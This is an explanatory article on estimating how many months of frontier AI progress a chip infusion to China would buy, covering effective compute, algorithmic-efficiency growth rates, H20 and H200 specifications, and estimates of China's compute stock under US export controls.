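# How Many Months of Frontier AI Progress a Compute Infusion Would Buy: Effective-Compute Estimates

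## Chip controls, frontier AI and the idea of a lag in months

Effective-compute estimates measure the benefit of extra AI chips in months of progress at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given date. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and every proposal to loosen the restrictions raises the question of how far the extra chips would carry Chinese developers towards the frontier. To estimate this, an analyst works out how much the new chips would add to a developer's computing power, adjusts for how well the developer's software uses that power, and divides the gain by the speed at which the frontier is moving. A result of five months means that the chips would improve the developer's models by as much as the leading models improve in five months.

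A compute infusion is a large and fairly sudden addition of advanced chips. The restricted state is the country that the chip controls target, which in practice is mainly China.

### What AI chips do

A modern AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, chips run the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, measure its errors and adjust the parameters to reduce them. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. An AI chip performs many thousands of these calculations in parallel, and analysts count them as floating-point operations (FLOP). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation that training a language model takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with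 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The final training run of a released model uses a small part of a developer's compute. Researchers first test new methods, mostly at smaller scale, and these experiments can use far more compute than the final run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating synthetic data.

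Chips also run finished models, a process called inference, to answer users' requests or work through the many successive steps of a longer task. One answer takes little compute, but OpenAI serves around a billion users, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company used roughly half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. It also estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, a unit that expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power. New chips can go to any of these uses, only some of which improve the next model.

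### The controls since October 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the dominant designer of such chips, built less powerful versions that fell under the limits, and a year later the department restricted those too. Nvidia then designed the H20. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*), and has since also licensed the stronger H200. On 16 November 2026 the department turned to chips outside China. Its new rule limits what American suppliers may ship to any data centre that sells computing power on a large scale to firms from countries under a US arms embargo, including China (ChinaTechNews, *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*,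 2026, citing CNN).

The administration is divided over how far to go. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler pressed the licensing staff he oversees to speed up H200 approvals. Anyone who decides on a licence has to weigh the seller's revenue against a strategic loss that is much harder to count. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, opens with the claim that the AI contest between the two countries "will shape the global balance of power for decades". If so, counting chips tells policymakers little about the strategic loss. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, treats the controls as an AI policy that happens to act on semiconductors,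 and warns that analysts without a definition of success will "measure what is easily quantifiable, not what matters". These concerns explain the interest in converting chip counts into a measure closer to AI capability.

### Physical compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Physical compute is the work that chips perform, measured in FLOP or equivalent chips. It is a poor guide to capability over time because developers keep learning to do more with each operation. Algorithmic efficiency measures this improvement as the capability a developer gets per unit of physical compute, relative to a base year. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares adjusting for algorithmic efficiency to correcting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012.

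Hernandez and Brown (2020), then at OpenAI, measured the effect in image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained a series of open-source models until each matched AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, and counted the operations this took. The best model needed 25 times fewer operations than AlexNet by 2018 and 44 times fewer by 2019. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs also grew 300,000-fold. Multiplying this growth by the 25-fold saving gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in what they called effective compute.

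The product is a hypothetical figure. Effective compute is the amount developers would have needed to match the models of 2018 if they had kept their 2012 methods and simply trained ever larger models, with more data and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that". Hernandez and Brown also considered asking what an elite team of 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe it. They described the 7.5 million figure as more speculative than the rest of their paper.

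Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* carried the term effective compute over to language models, defining it as the increase in scale that would match a given performance "absent innovation". In the underlying paper, Ho and colleagues assume that better methods make N parameters work like a larger number, N_eff, and D tokens like a larger number, D_eff, so effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff. They fitted this model to evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. This estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also covers the later stages, with a best guess of tenfold improvement a year and an 80% interval from twofold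 to 50-fold.

For present purposes the definition comes down to one line:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a developer trains a model in 2026 with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods that need a quarter of the compute that 2024's methods did, its algorithmic efficiency relative to 2024 is 4 and its effective compute is 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If new chips let it train with three times as much compute, physical compute triples to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and effective compute also triples, to 2.4 × 10²⁶. Efficiency cancels out of the ratio as long as the developer's methods stay the same, so an estimate can begin from chips alone.

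The formula holds exactly only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and there is evidence that some do not. Epoch AI points to experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If newer methods save more compute at larger scales, a developer short of chips that made a large purchase would raise its efficiency along with its compute. The measurement also depends on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* criticizes the 44-fold figure for using an easy target, which makes improvements in method look smaller than they are. Much of the measured gain also probably comes from better training data, so "algorithmic" is too narrow a word for it.

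### Why the answer comes in months

A threefold gain in effective compute means little to an official, and benchmark scores are not much more useful. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, from Stanford University's annual AI Index, but that number is hard to interpret. Hernandez and Brown noted that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five percentage points. Using a scale that merges many benchmarks, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. An official can compare seven months with the time it takes to field a weapon or patch a network.

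A lag in months also implies a difference in what models can do. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of software tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a human would need, doubles about every four months. On that trend, the models of a follower eight months behind can complete tasks a quarter as long as the leader's models can. But when the frontier speeds up, developers make more progress each month, so the same shipment of chips is equivalent to fewer months of progress.

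The word "lag" can refer to two quantities. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is today. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. Suppose the leader is at 170 on a capability index and gains 15 points a year, while the follower is at 160 and gains 10. The backward-looking lag is eight months, because the leader passed 160 eight months ago. The forward-looking lag is 12 months, the time the follower needs to gain 10 points.

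Suppose an infusion lifts the follower by five points at once and leaves its later pace unchanged. The backward-looking lag falls from eight months to four, and the forward-looking lag from 12 to six. The gain is therefore four months by the first measure and six by the second. An estimate that divides the five points by the speed of the frontier gives four months.

Analysts usually mean the backward-looking lag, because they can measure it from past results, while the forward-looking lag is a forecast that depends on the follower's future compute, talent and growth. The two can differ a lot. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 estimated that it was about five months behind on the backward-looking measure, but projected that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after that model's release.

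### From chips to months

An estimate has to pass through five steps, each with an assumption that someone can dispute.

1. Count the chips that will arrive, and convert them into H100-equivalents.
2. Divide the compute the buyer will then have by the compute it would have had anyway. The ratio is the compute multiplier.
3. Decide how the buyer will split the added chips between final training runs, experiments and inference.
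4. Decide what happens to its algorithmic efficiency, which may stay put, rise because of the extra experiments, or rise because ideas arrive from the leading developers.
5. Divide the gain in effective compute by the rate at which the frontier gains it.

The last step divides orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, because effective compute grows by multiplication. A developer with 200,000 H100-equivalents that receives 400,000 more has a compute multiplier of three. If it allocates the new chips as it did the old ones and keeps its methods, its effective compute also triples, which is just under half an order of magnitude. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a self-described speculative post from an AI safety group, estimates that a year of overall AI progress is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by about 15, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. At that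 rate, the infusion is worth a little under five months. If the developer instead uses every new chip to serve customers, its next training run is no larger and the direct gain is zero.

Even the multiplier depends on whose compute the analyst counts. CSIS projected that the United States would have about 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025, but argued that national totals are the wrong measure because China needs only enough concentrated compute for one laboratory to keep up. An extra 400,000 chips might add modestly to a country's stock but triple a single firm's.

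### Who makes the estimates

Research groups such as Epoch AI supply most of the inputs: counts of chips, training compute and benchmark trends. These groups don't sell chips, but much of their work began with other questions. Redwood Research, for example, studied effective compute to forecast what happens once AI systems automate AI research. An estimate that is good enough for that forecast can be too coarse for judging a single export licence.

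Think tanks that favour controls have an interest in finding that chip sales would advance China's AI by many months, because that strengthens the case for blocking them. Their findings do not always serve that interest. CSIS assumes that the United States must curb China's access to advanced chips, yet it concludes that China can probably already build clusters as large as those used for the biggest American training runs, and that the controls will constrain China mainly in the long run.

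AI companies disclose little about how they divide their chips or how good their methods are, so outsiders have to guess. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total capacity over time. Epoch's interval for Google DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. American developers also compete with Chinese ones, so chip controls that slow their rivals benefit them commercially, whatever their views on security. Chinese developers benefit from looking close to the frontier. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, but scaling01 observed that the selection included no long-context tests and little serious mathematics.

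Chip sellers want the estimated number of months to be small. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that China accounted for 9% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025 as domestic chipmakers took 41%. The sellers' best argument is that if Chinese buyers would otherwise buy domestic chips, an American sale mostly replaces compute they would have had anyway, and the multiplier shrinks towards one. How far that holds depends on how many chips Chinese factories can make and how good those chips are.

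## Turning a compute multiplier into months

Converting a compute multiplier into months takes one line of undisputed algebra and the growth rate of effective compute at the frontier, which outsiders know only roughly.

### The formula

Write C for physical compute, A for algorithmic efficiency and E for effective compute, so that E = C × A. Both factors grow by multiplication, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so it is convenient to state growth rates in natural logs per year. A quantity that grows fivefold a year has a rate of ln 5, or 1.61. If the frontier's physical compute grows at rate g_C and its algorithmic efficiency at rate g_A, its effective compute after t years is

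E(t) = E(0) × e^((g_C + g_A) × t)

The frontier has multiplied its effective compute by m when (g_C + g_A) × t equals ln m. Solving for t and multiplying by 12 gives the time in months:

months = 12 × ln(m) / (g_C + g_A)

If a follower uses the leader's algorithms, the two differ only in compute, and the follower's backward-looking lag is 12 × ln(C_leader / C_follower) / (g_C + g_A) months. Chips that multiply the follower's compute by m divide that ratio by m, which shortens the lag by 12 × ln(m) / (g_C + g_A) months. A follower whose methods are only half as efficient has a longer lag, but the chips shorten it by the same number of months because they don't change the efficiency gap.

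The answer changes if the follower cannot learn from the leader's research, and its methods improve only as its own researchers get more compute for experiments. It then retraces the leader's path, so when it is a year behind in compute, it is also a year behind in methods. Its lag depends on compute growth alone, and the divisor shrinks to g_C. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model with a similar link, in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

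Because the formula uses the logarithm of m, every doubling of compute adds the same number of months. If the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it doubles every 3.1 months. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents is then worth 3.1 months of progress, as is going from one million to two million.

### How fast the frontier's compute grows

The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, uses the same central figure. Epoch AI finds slightly lower rates in other samples. Compute for AI models in general has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. In data up to January 2025, it grew 4.2-fold a year for the largest language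 model outside China at each date and 4.8-fold for the ten largest. The choice between 4.2 and 5 makes little difference once they are converted to natural logs, 1.44 and 1.61.

The fivefold annual growth in training compute may not last. Part of it comes from longer training runs, and Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown 1.4-fold a year. It also argues that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense, a limit developers would reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year. Chip supply is another limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, and the leading companies have outpaced it by taking a rising share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that within a few years these companies may hold so much of the world's compute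 that their own can grow little faster than chip production.

Spending has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported on 18 November 2026 that compute spending is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year. Together these rates imply that total compute is growing roughly sixfold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI, though some of that compute serves customers.

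Evidence about recent training runs is thin. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For Anthropic's later Mythos model, Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) gives only a guess of 10²⁷ FLOP, inferred from the company's overall chip supply.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency improves

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate for pre-training, about threefold a year, became the standard figure, but it is now historical because their data end in 2023. The estimate is also imprecise. Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold after a later update of the data. It also reports researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that the study treats every developer's methods as equally good at any given date, and that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

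Several other estimates are close to threefold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) took the fall in the price of using open models, removed the part due to cheaper hardware, and got about threefold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker get about 3.5-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) adds a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a finished model, whereas A in the formula concerns the compute needed to train one.

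Newer estimates that use broader measures of capability are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, merged 38 benchmarks into one scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They estimated the effect of compute alone from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share a training recipe and differ in scale. On average, each unit increase in the natural log of compute added 0.168 points to a model's score on the paper's scale. Better methods and data added a further 0.297 points a year at constant compute. Matching that yearly gain with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute, so efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The estimate is very uncertain because the three Llama families gave different slopes, and the resulting range runs from no gain to 50-fold. The newest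 family alone implies 20-fold, which the researchers distrust but saw no strong reason to exclude.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. For each level of capability, it tracks the models that reached that level with the least training compute so far, and one way of averaging the results gives 60-fold a year. Epoch AI records the author's overall guess as 20-fold. Both numbers describe how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. That rate may be faster than the frontier's own progress, because later developers can copy methods and train on better models' outputs. Both numbers are therefore poor choices for g_A, which should describe the leader's progress.

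The best guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's newsletter is one researcher's personal view, not the organisation's estimate. It is still the most useful single figure for the present because it includes the later stages of training. Much recent progress in those stages has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks. Software gains that large come in jumps, so a smooth yearly rate can be badly wrong over any particular six months.

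The formula could give too few months if better methods save more compute at larger scales. In Gundlach's experiments at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), all the innovations tested together cut the compute needed 7.9-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues' 2024 study implies a 22,000-fold gain over a decade of frontier training. If a few scale-dependent innovations account for the difference, some of what analysts record as g_A is a by-product of growing C. Nobody can say how large any error is, because the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the largest known training run used some 500 million times as much.

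### The 15-fold estimate

In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that training compute would grow 3.5-fold a year, below Epoch AI's trend, because he did not expect runs to keep getting longer. As a check, he multiplied growth in spending (about 2.6-fold) by the improvement in FLOP per dollar (about 1.35-fold), which also gives about 3.5. He put algorithmic progress at 4.5-fold a year, above the usual threefold, because the usual figure measures only how well a model predicts text and misses gains from reinforcement learning, better data and better tools around the model. Multiplied together, these give a combined rate of about 16-fold a year, which he gave as 15 a month later.

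Greenblatt calls his 4.5-fold figure for software improvement a best guess made by eye and says he is sympathetic to much higher values. Multiplying Epoch AI's fivefold compute growth by the older threefold efficiency gain also gives 15, but the agreement is partly luck, because Greenblatt's compute figure is lower and his software figure is higher. If compute keeps growing fivefold and software improves 4.5-fold, the combined rate is about 22-fold.

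His later posts also imply faster growth. In April 2026 he estimated that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% to 80% of all AI progress, compared with the 55% that his 2025 figures imply when measured in logs. If compute supplies at most 40% and grows 3.5-fold a year, total growth is at least 23-fold a year. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that he had expected frontier progress in 2026 to be a little slower than in 2025 but now expected it to be a good deal faster. So 15-fold is probably too low for late 2026.

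### Multipliers of 3.5 and 10

Large H20 and H200 sales to China might produce a multiplier of m = 3.5. At Greenblatt's rate of 15-fold growth a year, that equals 12 × ln 3.5 / ln 15 = 12 × 1.253 / 2.708, or about 5.6 months of progress. The table gives the same calculation for other growth rates and for a tenfold multiplier.

| Yearly growth at the frontier | Effective compute, per year | Months for m = 3.5 | Months for m = 10 |
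|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4.2×, efficiency ignored | 4.2× | 10.5 | 19.3 |
| Compute 5×, efficiency ignored | 5× | 9.3 | 17.2 |
| Compute 4.2×, efficiency 3× | 12.6× | 5.9 | 10.9 |
| Greenblatt's combined rate | 15× | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| Compute 5×, efficiency 6× | 30× | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Compute 5×, efficiency 10× | 50× | 3.8 | 7.1 |

Leaving out algorithmic efficiency nearly doubles the estimate, from 5.6 or 5.9 months to 10.5 for the smaller multiplier, and from 10 or 11 months to about 19 for the larger one. Plausible disagreements over the chip count change the estimate less. If the smaller multiplier is 3 or 4 instead of 3.5, the 5.6 months become 4.9 or 6.1. Epoch AI's newsletter gives an 80% interval for software progress of twofold to 50-fold a year. With fivefold annual compute growth, that interval puts the estimate for the 3.5 multiplier between 2.7 and 6.5 months.

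The Llama measurements allow a check that doesn't require a separate figure for software. Multiplying compute by 3.5 adds 0.168 × ln 3.5, or 0.21 points, on the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues used. The frontier was gaining 0.55 points a year when they wrote, so the chips are worth about 4.6 months of progress. By the same method, a tenfold multiplier is worth 8.4 months.

Scott Alexander's post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a much more generous rule of thumb. Alexander writes that a tenfold compute advantage corresponds to a lead of about one to two years, or half to one model generation, such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. He gives no derivation. By the formula, a one-year lead implies that the frontier's effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a two-year lead implies only 3.2-fold growth, which is slower than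 the growth in physical compute alone.

The middle of Alexander's range, about 18 months, is close to the result of dividing by compute growth alone. But he also argues that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen. If so, the follower has the leader's algorithms, the divisor should include algorithmic progress as well as compute growth, and tenfold compute gains the follower about ten months, just below the bottom of his range. His estimate of half a generation also looks high. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and tenfold compute adds about 0.39, a little over a third of the gap.

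### What happens when the frontier speeds up

The growth rate affects every estimate, whichever chips are involved, so it is the first assumption to examine. It has also changed recently. Since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year, compared with six for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined.

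Progress may have sped up again since then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included. That lower figure fits the formula better because a follower is trying to catch up with the best model from any company.

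Greenblatt's 15-fold yearly rate dates from the period that METR used as its baseline, so the two estimates combine easily. If the frontier moves 1.4 times as fast, a 3.5-fold multiplier is worth 4.0 months instead of 5.6. At twice the speed, it is worth 2.8 months, and a tenfold multiplier is worth 5.1. Doubling the logarithmic growth rate squares the yearly factor, so effective compute would grow 225-fold a year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If compute still grows fivefold a year, software would have to improve 45-fold a year, near the top of the newsletter's interval.

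That is high enough to suggest another possibility, that each unit of effective compute now yields more capability than before. If effective compute is growing faster, a given chip sale is worth fewer months of progress. If it is growing at the same rate as before but yields more capability, for the follower's models as well as the frontier's, the sale is worth as many months as before and adds more capability.

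If effective compute grows faster, the same chips are worth fewer months but close the same share of a given gap in ECI points. A follower 14 points behind trails by 12 months when the frontier gains 14 points a year, and chips worth 5.6 months lift it by about 6.5 points, just under half of the gap. If the frontier's pace doubles, the lag falls to six months and the chips are worth 2.8 months, but they still add about 6.5 points. The sale is no less important, because each month now represents 2.3 points of progress instead of 1.2. An official who compares a 5.6-month estimate based on 2025 growth rates with a six-month lag measured at the faster pace would wrongly conclude that the chips close nearly all of the gap.

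## How much compute H20 and H200 sales would add

A compute multiplier comes from four numbers, and analysts have to estimate each of them separately. If N chips arrive, each with the processing power of p H100s, and the buyer would otherwise have had a stock of B H100-equivalents, then

m = 1 + a × N × p / B

where a is the share of the new compute that adds to the buyer's stock instead of replacing chips it would have obtained anyway. If a country with 2.5 million H100-equivalents receives 500,000 H200s, each worth one H100, and all of them are additional, m is 1.2. If half of them replace other purchases, m is 1.1. For the H200, analysts largely agree on p. They disagree much more about B, and the values they assumed for N turned out furthest from what happened.

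### Processing power and memory bandwidth

The two specifications that matter most when comparing AI chips are processing power, the number of calculations a chip can do each second, and memory bandwidth, the speed at which it moves data between its memory and the units that do the arithmetic. The specifications below come mainly from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours chip controls, and *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Hopper is the Nvidia chip generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20, and Blackwell is the newer generation.

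| Chip | Processing power at 8 bits (TFLOP/s) | Relative to H100 | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | about 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 0.76 | 3.2 | 0.97 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1 | 4.8 | 1.45 |
| Nvidia B30A (reported design) | about 2,500 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
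| Nvidia B300 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 2.4 |

Nvidia planned the B30A, a half-size Blackwell chip, for China, but President Trump declined to approve it, so its figures come from press reports. The H20's bandwidth is inferred from IFP's finding that the chip is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, and it agrees with the commonly reported figure.

The processing column assumes that every chip calculates with 8-bit numbers. Blackwell chips, unlike Hopper and Ascend chips, can also use 4-bit numbers, which makes calculations less precise but two to three times as fast. At the end of 2025, IFP knew of no leading developer that had achieved this speedup when training a large model. If developers learn to do so, the H200 will fall further behind the B300.

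The H20 ranks last in processing power but has more memory bandwidth than the H100. US officials had mainly limited processing power, so Nvidia cut the H20's to about 15% of the H200's and kept its memory fast.

That trade suits inference, where a model writes an answer one token at a time and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. A model with 50 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 50 gigabytes. An H100 can read that much 66 times a second and an H20 about 80 times, so they can generate at most 66 and 80 tokens a second, respectively, for a single answer. Each token needs roughly 100 billion operations, so even the H20 would be using less than 3% of its processing power. Serving many users together uses more of that power, but memory usually remains the bottleneck. In training, all the data is available in advance, so the chip can run a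 large batch through the model each time it reads the parameters, and processing power becomes the limit.

The choice of measure therefore changes the estimated size of a country's stock. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, counts about 1.5 million H20s that Chinese firms bought legally before April 2025. These equal 224,000 H100s by processing power but about 1.8 million by memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk estimates China's total compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and switching the H20s alone to memory bandwidth would raise that to about 4.4 million. The effect of a new sale also depends on the measure, as another 1.3 million H20s would add about 7% to China's stock for training and about 35% for inference.

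Memory bandwidth is a poor measure of how fast a chip reads a long prompt, which depends on processing power, and of how well many chips work together on one very large model. Nvidia advertises its Blackwell systems as 30 times better than the H200 at inference, but IFP attributes a factor of 2 to giving only the Blackwells a 4-bit model and a factor of 3.5 to linking the H200s poorly. Comparing performance per dollar removes another factor of 2.5, leaving an advantage of about 1.7 times. Industry experts told IFP that the advantage would be 2.5 to 5 times for typical large models if the H200s stay in their standard groups of eight.

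Chips also perform below their specifications. DeepSeek's engineers found that the Ascend 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance, compared with the 76% its specifications imply. Chinese developers have mostly trained on American chips and used Huawei's for inference, partly because Huawei's software crashes more often.

### The stock China would have anyway

ChinaTalk arrived at about 2.8 million by adding up every route by which Chinese firms obtain compute. A companion article reached about the same figure by working backwards from the compute that Chinese models seem to need. ChinaTalk strongly doubts that either figure is accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

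| Source of compute | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Overseas data centres, rented or dedicated | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic figure. But according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, which Huawei stockpiled before the United States tightened its controls. Huawei's shipments so far are therefore a poor guide to how many chips China's factories can make.

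On smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of the compute inside China, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the flow in two ways, using indictments and press investigations to count chips leaving legal supply chains, and reporting on China's grey market to estimate the number of dealers and how much each one sells. The publicly documented allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that. Any estimate above that total depends on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI assumes is between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. A single new case can change an estimate considerably, as when ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors brought charges over diverted Supermicro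 servers.

Customs records offer some independent evidence of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Overseas data centres are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's estimate. Chinese firms can legally rent advanced chips abroad, and ChinaTalk had to guess how many undiscovered arrangements exist. It also suggests that long-distance delays keep these chips from being useful for large training runs, but this is doubtful because the delay that matters in training is between chips in the same data centre. China's restrictions on sending its users' data abroad may be a stronger obstacle.

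A US rule on foreign data centres, which took effect on 19 November 2026, may shrink this part of the stock. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia, where ByteDance uses a large cluster. It is too early to tell how much existing capacity Chinese firms will lose. Without any overseas compute, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million, or about 2 million with Epoch AI's figure for smuggling, and every multiplier calculated from it rises.

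### Published estimates of the increase

Just before the April 2025 ban, IFP estimated that a $16 billion order by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for about 1.3 million H20s would more than double China's stock of the chip. IFP also described the order as over six times the size of Colossus, xAI's cluster and then the world's largest. That is true by number of chips, but in processing power the order equals about 194,000 H100s, or roughly one Colossus.

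To estimate the effect of B30A sales, IFP compares the compute that the United States and China would acquire from chips made in 2026. It assumes that American companies design chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s, that US buyers get three-quarters of the chips that do not go to China, and that Chinese companies make the equivalent of 167,000 B300s. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States gets 31 times as much new compute as China. Nine other scenarios vary the size of the sales and whether chips for China come at the expense of other buyers. If China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, its share before the controls, the US advantage falls to 4.0 or 3.3 times, depending on whether other buyers lose chips. In the most extreme scenario, China gets 45% of all American AI chips and 1.1 times as much new compute as the United States.

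In one of the nine scenarios, China buys no chips legally but smuggles 4% of American output. The American advantage still falls to about 11.7, because the smuggled chips outnumber China's own. Legal sales at the pre-control share would raise China's new compute 7.8-fold if there were no smuggling, but only 2.9-fold if smuggling were already at this level.

For the H200, IFP starts from an American compute advantage of 21 to 49 times. The lower figure applies if developers train with 8-bit numbers, and the higher one if American companies make full use of Blackwell's 4-bit speed. Unlimited H200 sales would cut the advantage to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, though IFP's detailed results put the low end at 1.3. IFP assumes that Chinese buyers spend as much as they would have on B30As but get 70% as much compute for their money, and that Beijing adds up to $15 billion in subsidies. It also assumes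 that some Blackwell smuggling continues alongside legal sales. The starting figure excludes smuggling, so IFP's comparison attributes to H200 sales some of the increase in Chinese compute that smuggling would cause anyway.

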